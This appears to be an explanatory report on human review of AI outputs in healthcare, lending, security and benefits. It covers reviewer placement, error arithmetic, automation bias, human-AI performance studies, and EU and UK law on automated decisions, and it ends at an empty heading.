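# Human review of AI outputs in healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and public administration

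## What is human-in-the-loop review, and where in a decision can the reviewer stand?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, change or reject an AI system's output before it can take effect. In a hospital, software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. In a bank, a model scores a loan application and a credit analyst signs off on the decision. Security teams use human-in-the-loop review when software recommends disconnecting an infected laptop from the network, and public agencies use it for benefit claims. The reviewer is the person whose approval the process requires, whatever their job title. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation.

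*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people's responses help to train the model. Review in banks and hospitals is closest to the weapons sense, because someone has to give approval.

### A gate, a switch, or nobody

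In human-on-the-loop supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish this from human-in-the-loop review by what happens if the person does nothing. They describe a person in the loop as a gate, because no decision comes out without that person's action, and a person on the loop as a switch, because the decision goes out unless the person intervenes. A compulsory signature is a gate even if the signer hardly looks at the page.

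An older engineering scale ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto. This is only one step among several on the scale, but it changes the reviewer's job, because the computer now goes ahead if the reviewer does nothing.

In full automation, no reviewer stands in either place. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's data protection regulator, describes a system that decides whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay, and another that automatically refuses an online credit application. Lawyers call these solely automated decisions because they are made without meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer with the authority, information and time to reach a different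 result.

Some papers use these terms differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop", including someone who merely could intervene, so the term covers much of what Baum and Laux would call "on the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) ties the terms to risk instead, using in-the-loop for high- and medium-risk uses and on-the-loop for low-risk ones. This definition confuses how a process runs with how it ought to run. For example, a security team may let software isolate laptops without asking anyone because the stakes are high and a delay of minutes matters. The gate test avoids this confusion, and anyone can check its result against a workflow diagram.

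The test applies to each action separately, so a single product can pass it for some actions and fail it for others. For example, security software might isolate a laptop automatically but need a person's approval before wiping the disk.

Some people also supervise the system without handling individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places them "over the loop", where they set objectives and review aggregate performance, and warns that they see harm to individuals late. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. In its hospital examples, only the radiologist can protect a patient from a wrong report, by correcting what the AI wrote. A system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

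### Seven places to stand

A reviewer can judge the case before seeing the AI's output. In the GEMINI study, published as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recalling the woman but the AI tool favoured recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the AI's regions of interest marked.

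That panel was already in another position, judging with the output in view. Some screening services are designed this way. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes "concurrent overlay" designs, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram with the software's marks and scores available on the screen. The radiologist alone decides, but does not form a judgement independently of the AI. This matters if an organisation wants a second opinion in the ordinary sense. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), mentions a compromise for work that is not urgent, in which operators record their own decision before seeing the system's.

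Reviewers can also come in at the end, to approve a finished draft or decision. Suppose security software raises an alert (a case flagged for a person to investigate) about a laptop that has begun contacting an unfamiliar server. The software gathers the logs, writes a summary and prepares the command that will isolate the machine. The laptop stays connected until an analyst presses "approve" or "reject". The analyst starts from the software's conclusion and can decide without opening the logs.

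Other reviewers handle only the cases that the AI refers to them. The EDPS gives the example of a system that checks welfare eligibility. When a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, or there are signs of hardship that no document proves, the system should alert a caseworker and, if necessary, hand the claim over. Claims that fit the criteria can go through without a caseworker.

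A lender might prefer to have people review only refusals, because a refusal does the applicant immediate and visible harm. Its software grants every loan application above a cut-off score at once. Below the cut-off, it prepares a refusal, which a credit analyst must confirm or overturn before the applicant hears the decision.

An on-the-loop reviewer watches the system act and can stop it. In the laptop example, the software now isolates the machine immediately. The analyst sees the action on a dashboard and can reconnect the machine, but it stays isolated if the analyst is away. Whether this is better depends on whether it is worse to let an infection spread for an hour or to leave a nurse or a trader without a computer for an hour.

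The last place a reviewer can stand is after the decision, on appeal. For example, an online lender automatically refuses an application, the applicant asks for a person to look at it, and a member of staff reopens the file. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* uses an online credit decision as one of its examples. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, a commentary on the European right "to obtain human intervention", counts such an appeal as human-in-the-loop automation. It does not count under the gate test, because the refusal took effect before any person saw it. An appeal also depends on the applicant knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to complain.

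Organisations can combine these positions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends doing so according to the stakes. For instance, a benefits agency could have staff monitor routine payments on a dashboard but require a signature for payments above a certain sum or to vulnerable claimants.

### Who chooses the cases

Reviewers who handle only referrals, only refusals or only appeals see a caseload that has already been sorted, and that sorting is part of the decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and that appointing competent reviewers is not enough.

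In breast screening, the choice of a risk threshold can matter more than a radiologist's decision about any single examination. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Swedish simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues in which software cleared every examination with a risk score of 3 or less, on a scale that runs up to 10, and two radiologists read the others. The researchers chose that cut-off in advance to remove about half of all examinations from the radiologists' workload. In a clinic that worked this way, the radiologists would have full authority over the examinations they read, but whoever set the cut-off would decide which ones reached them.

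Sorting can still leave every case to human review. In the MASAI trial, another Swedish study in the same review, radiologists read every examination, and the score determined whether one or two of them read it.

If a lender's analysts review only refusals, they will find some wrongful refusals but no wrongful approvals. When the model approves a loan for someone who cannot repay it, the lender discovers the mistake months later, and only if someone traces the missed payments back to the model. Automatic approvals seem harmless because nobody complains about them at the time.

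Referral works only if the system can tell that a case is hard. Even then, the EDPS warns, a system may register high uncertainty and continue because nobody built in a way to hand the case to a person. Confident mistakes are worse because the system treats them as routine cases. *Beyond accuracy* notes that the scores it used to route outputs describe the routing procedure and are not a validated measure of confidence in the final answer. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers' decisions, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is.

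An agency can try to cover the gap by checking a sample of the automatic decisions. It learns something about the system this way, but only after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS also notes that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, particularly if the system does badly for a small group of people.

*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines official documents on Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications. The system can make a positive finding on eligibility automatically, and it routes applications to officers. According to the immigration department's own impact assessment, officers are not told the rules behind the sorting and do not receive the system's analysis. This sensibly prevents them from relying on that analysis, but it also leaves them unable to notice when the sorting has gone wrong. The assessment gives little detail on how the routing affects what happens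 to an application, so outsiders are not well placed to notice such errors either.

### What the reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop. Some are unflattering, such as preserving a job or serving as proof that something has been done. Four of the roles matter most in the sectors compared here.

The obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of accusations that a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, review helped a great deal but still let through far too many false accusations.

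The override rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change or reject, does not show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and changes 50. The override rate is 5 per cent whichever 50 the reviewer changes. If the reviewer corrects the 50 wrong outputs, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, is 100 per cent. If the reviewer instead makes 50 correct outputs wrong, the catch rate is zero and the number of errors doubles. The false-override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, is then 50 out of 950, or about 5.3 per cent.

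Reviewers also supply context that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available if needed. That assumption holds for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. Because the software has not malfunctioned, better testing would not necessarily remove the need for the doctor.

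The person affected by a decision may also want reasons. Someone who knows why a lender refused them a loan can decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. To give those reasons honestly, a reviewer needs some understanding of how the system reached its output; otherwise, they are inventing an explanation after the fact.

Finally, organisations and regulators want someone to be accountable. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. They also describe reviewers who have none of these and are blamed anyway.

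Each of these reasons for review requires the reviewer to have different powers, so a reviewer may serve one and not another. An organisation that says only that it has "a human in the loop" has not specified which ones its reviewer serves. A reviewer must be able to change the result to correct an error, but can explain a decision by understanding it, without any power to alter it. Crootof and colleagues observe that a reviewer may absorb blame merely by being present. A bank employee who can explain a refusal but cannot reopen the file gives the applicant reasons but cannot correct a mistake. A radiologist who reads a mammogram without seeing the AI's output provides a good independent check, but does not know why the software disagreed.

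A human reviewer's approval may achieve very little if it is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that approval of each decision will turn into rubber-stamping when volumes are high.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It often occurs alongside cursory review, but a reviewer can also study a file carefully and still defer to the machine. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no decision proceeds without the click, but Baum and Laux deny that this person is overseeing anything. An attentive supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better, even without approving each decision.

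## When does a human check reduce errors, and why does it often fail to?

A reviewer removes errors by correcting wrong outputs and adds errors by changing correct ones. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, h the reviewer's catch rate and f the false-override rate. After review, the share of wrong outputs is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − h) counts the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, and (1 − e)f counts the errors that the reviewer introduced. Without review the share is simply e, so review lowers the number of errors only if

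e·h > (1 − e)·f

Suppose that 20 in 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, and that a reviewer corrects half of them but wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct ones. Ten of the original errors remain and the reviewer introduces about 29 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to about 39. Because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, even a low rate of wrongly changing correct outputs adds many errors.

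As an AI becomes more accurate, reviewers can wrongly override a smaller share of its correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. If reviewers catch half of the AI's errors, the break-even false-override rate is about 5.6 per cent when one output in ten is wrong, 1 per cent when one in fifty is, and 0.1 per cent when one in 500 is. A bank could therefore upgrade its model, keep the same analysts working in the same way, and find that their review now adds errors overall.

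This count gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the original 20 errors do 200 units of harm. After review, the 10 missed errors and 29 wrong overrides do about 129, so review reduces the total. In this example, it does so once a missed error is about three times as harmful as a wrong override. A wrong override can also be worse than a missed error. For example, a security analyst who stops the software from isolating an infected laptop may do more harm than one who approves an unnecessary isolation.

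Checking also takes reviewers' time, which can exceed the time it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error if the draft contains one. Repairing the error takes 10 minutes, but a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, so each error caught saves 590 minutes. At an error rate of e, the reviewer initially spends about 5/e minutes per error found. This saves time overall only if e is above 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. The model assumes that checking never introduces errors, so the real threshold would be higher.

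An organisation that wants to stop checking must also know that its AI's error rate is low enough. Lijo calculates that it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.85 per cent.

### Suspicion and skill

The catch rate and the false-override rate tend to rise together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they object. Reviewers who become more suspicious object to more outputs, both wrong and right. To catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs, they have to get better at telling the two apart.

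Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers to measure how often they caught wrong figures and how often they rejected correct ones. Each worker saw tables from company reports and a greenhouse gas emissions figure labelled as AI output, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Workers with a low opinion of AI caught more errors than AI enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures.

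Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and suspicion helps when more than half of the outputs are wrong. If only 2 per cent were wrong, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good, so these results are weak grounds for simply hiring sceptics.

The workers' success also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. Omissions are harder still to catch, because a reviewer who reads only a summary cannot see what it left out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can consist entirely of statements from its source and still reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out.

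### How reviewers come to miss errors

Automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss errors they could have caught. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly varied whether an AI assistant's answers were right. Their 1,372 participants accepted faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a test in which even experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, though less often than novices. Gaube and colleagues trace concern about automation bias to research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, including Bainbridge's work from 1983.

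Anchoring occurs when an initial answer influences later judgement, whether the answer comes from a machine or a colleague. A credit analyst who sees "refuse" before opening the file may look in it for reasons to refuse. Seeing an answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

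In the last of five experiments, participants who were automatically shown an AI's answer declined to reply 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw no AI answer. When wrong answers cost money, the figures were 7 and 39 per cent. In an earlier experiment, when no money was at stake, access to AI raised participants' average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

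Film trivia is very different from a benefit claim, and participants had little reason to expect such consistently bad advice. But caseworkers are likely to ask for another document or consult a colleague when they think "I don't know", and they will do neither if the answer on the screen keeps them from thinking it.

Anchoring also makes a second reviewer less likely to catch errors. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked from automated suggestions made more systematic errors, while people working alone made more random ones. Two reviewers who start from the same draft may agree because the draft misled them both.

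Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when there are few to find, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a similar result from an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Many real systems make mistakes rarely enough for this to matter. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. A reviewer can go a long time without seeing such an error even while a busy hospital accumulates many.

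Checking less is sometimes the right response to a better system. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time on each draft as the AI improves, while the share of drafts that still contain an error after review stays the same until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. The harm comes from overestimating the AI. In the example with the 600-minute error, if the true error rate is above 8.5 per cent and the reviewer thinks it is ten times lower, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of reviewing time per draft, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the extra errors.

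Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When Lijo understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

Workload makes these problems worse. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. A manager who measures only time will prefer the second analyst.

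That manager may also overestimate how much time AI saves. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its 2025 test of AI on professional tasks, it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than human experts. Lijo contrasts this with the GDPval paper's figure for GPT-5, which is only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once the time for an expert to review each output and redo the failures is included. If an organisation sets its staffing by the 100-times figure, its reviewers won't have time to do that checking and rework.

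*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this conflict is unavoidable when general-purpose AI produces a whole analysis. To find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save. The argument is convincing for an intelligence assessment that weighs many uncertain sources, but not for every output. For example, an official can check a quoted date against a document in seconds if the draft links to the right page.

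*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives some evidence for this. A default judgment is a court's ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded, and reviewers must check that the file meets a list of requirements. Reviewers were more accurate when they used an AI assistant that cited the documents, and they were 24 to 34 per cent faster, depending on the requirement.

Reviewers can also lose skill gradually. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to stay competent at overseeing an AI, but the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. An analyst who has written hundreds of credit reports can recognise a weak one, but a newcomer who has only approved drafts may never learn to. This argument is plausible but not backed by data. Most experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether reviewers get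 worse over several years. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI to overcome human imperfections, then appoint people with the same imperfections to oversee it.

Finally, agreeing is often easier and safer than disagreeing. In the emissions experiment, some workers had to type the right figure when they rejected the AI's, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Making overrides more work thus lowers both the catch rate and the false-override rate. For a highly accurate system, that could reduce the total number of errors, but it is a poor choice if the missed errors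 are the serious ones.

Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to accept the AI's recommendation. A benefits officer who approves a wrong recommendation can blame the system, but one who wrongly overrides it must defend the decision alone.

Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers and found no meaningful effect. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent. The feedback may have mattered more than the money, but the experiment can't separate their effects because it changed both at once.

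### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little, which raises the false-override rate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and others showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall.

However, people can override good advice without being hostile to machines. One figure in the emissions experiment was correct, but workers could see this only if they understood two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity, and 79 per cent rejected it. They lacked the knowledge to judge it, and the same lack of knowledge makes people miss conceptual errors. Encouraging such reviewers to trust the AI more would lead them to reject fewer correct answers but miss more errors.

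### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. The researchers expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

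Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment from the meta-analysis, for example, participants saw an AI's prediction and then made the final decision, using the same interface for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks in the table.

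| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI's error rate was 27 per cent in both cases, so the difference came from what people did with its answers. To bring errors down to 10 per cent, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. The people judging hotel reviews got 31 per cent wrong, so they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI.

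Vendors who report that clinicians or analysts do better with their software are usually comparing them with people working alone. Such a result is a good reason to give people the software, but showing that their approval improves on the software's own decisions requires measuring the AI alone. Even if human review lowers accuracy on average, that is not a reason to remove reviewers everywhere. An accuracy score usually counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as one error each, but a hospital should weigh them differently.

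The negative average seems to persist with newer AI, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later examined experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI by itself (g = −0.35). Excluding unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

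AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The experiments also varied so much that the average result is a poor forecast for any particular bank or hospital.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that most experiments never gave people a chance to learn when to trust the AI. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. When participants saw the AI's explanations but received no feedback, the human–AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations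 and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the uncertainty range included zero.

The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still weak because none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. It also gives little reassurance to organisations whose reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. A lender, for example, learns whether accepted borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have.

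A person and an AI together are most likely to outperform either alone when the reviewer is better than the AI at the task, or when they are good at different cases and the reviewer can tell which cases each handles better. Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task had better results than those that did not, although other features of those experiments could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues write that gains are well documented when people and AI judge a case independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. This avoids anchoring because the person commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's, but it saves them little time because they still have to do the whole task.

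## What does the law count as real human involvement?

In Europe, the rules for a decision depend on whether a person really took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Organisations may make these solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, organisations must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it, and they must give meaningful information about the logic behind it. A decision with real human involvement does not carry these extra duties, though the rest of the GDPR still applies. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer and to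 exaggerate what the reviewer does.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating the accounts of drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and for telling drivers too little about how this worked. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says that people are now involved in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*).

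The GDPR does not define how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22, so regulators have issued guidance. In a 2019 summary of that guidance, the ICO said that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it.

### When a score is already the decision

Many lenders buy a credit score from another company and make the final decision themselves. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that producing such a score can itself count as a decision under Article 22, so the article can apply to the company that produces the score and not only to the lender.

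The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned OQ, a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

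OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU found that all three conditions in the article were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To find a significant effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, the CJEU held that producing it was already a decision about OQ.

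The judges also wanted to prevent two companies from avoiding the duty to explain by dividing the work between them. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The lender might have to, but it generally would not know that logic.

The judgment made this kind of credit scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The National Law Review notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

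Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, notes that the result depends on the factual finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. The CJEU gave no percentage, so banks cannot tell from the judgment exactly where the line is. A bank whose analysts approve one in five low-scoring applicants is probably safer than one whose analysts approve one in 200.

The CJEU also looked at how closely refusals followed the scores, not at how carefully bank staff read the file. Careful analysts who use a very good score may refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off, just as careless ones would. Their bank therefore needs other evidence that they decide for themselves, such as records of what they examined.

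It is less clear how far the ruling applies when a bank calculates its own scores. The concern about a gap is weaker there because the bank has the information it needs to explain its refusal. The reasoning applies more easily when a hospital or benefits agency buys risk scores from an outside company and nearly always follows them.

### Britain's test, and the managers who skipped the low scores

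Britain has kept the distinction between human and solely automated decisions but made the automated ones easier to justify. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that British organisations can now base such decisions on their own legitimate interests, which EU organisations cannot do. British organisations that do this must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and give them access to a human reviewer.

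Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information. To automate them, organisations generally need explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and must meet further conditions, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. Health data counts as sensitive, so a hospital has less freedom to automate decisions than a lender.

Under the ICO's draft guidance on the new rules, published on 31 March 2026, reviewers must have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. People who designed the system do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work before the case arose. So a bank cannot claim human involvement in a refusal merely because its staff chose the cut-off score.

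This guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the update is complete. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is also still to come.

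The ICO has applied the test to recruitment, where employers use software to score job applicants. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it spoke to more than 30 employers. Most said the scores only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed them and chose whom to take forward.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, however, the ICO says it frequently saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. It gives the example of a manager who sees every candidate marked red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

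The same manager can therefore make human decisions about some candidates and automated ones about others. Giving the manager more authority would not help, because the manager already had the power to advance a red candidate and never looked for a reason to do so. The employer must either have someone weigh up every application or provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO does not say how many candidates went unexamined or how many of them deserved to advance. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that nominal review happens, but it does not show how often it happens or how much harm it does. It also concerned hiring, which is outside the four sectors compared here, but a credit analyst or fraud investigator with a long queue sorted by score could easily work the same way.

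It also gives a reason to be cautious about what organisations report. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Most of the employers in the recruitment inquiry would presumably have said they checked too.

### What the AI Act requires

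The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems whether or not a person approves each output. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop the systems, which must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it with a button or something similar.

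Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This is a modest requirement, because people can know about automation bias and still have it.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A bank or hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system.

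The article does not specify how much time a reviewer should have for each case. A regulator could treat time as part of the necessary support. Until one does, a lender could give a well-trained analyst 400 files a day and claim to comply.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

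| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans, if the software is a medical device that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | – |
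| Deciding who is eligible for public benefits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Isolating infected computers | Normally no | – |

Annex III expressly excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, so a bank's fraud software can block a payment without meeting Article 14. The exclusion does not affect the GDPR. The Dutch regulator applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's system, which temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. The ICO also recognises in its draft that automatically freezing a bank account can have a significant effect on some customers.

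The entry on public benefits has no exclusion for fraud. If an agency uses software to decide whether to cut or reclaim someone's benefits, calling the software a fraud tool does not exempt it from the Act.

Cybersecurity tools mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. But under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Software that isolates laptops at a power company would therefore normally need no human overseer under Article 14. It might need one if the company also used it to monitor and evaluate employees, because Annex III covers that use separately. Otherwise, the Act lets security teams choose which actions require approval.

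### Other countries

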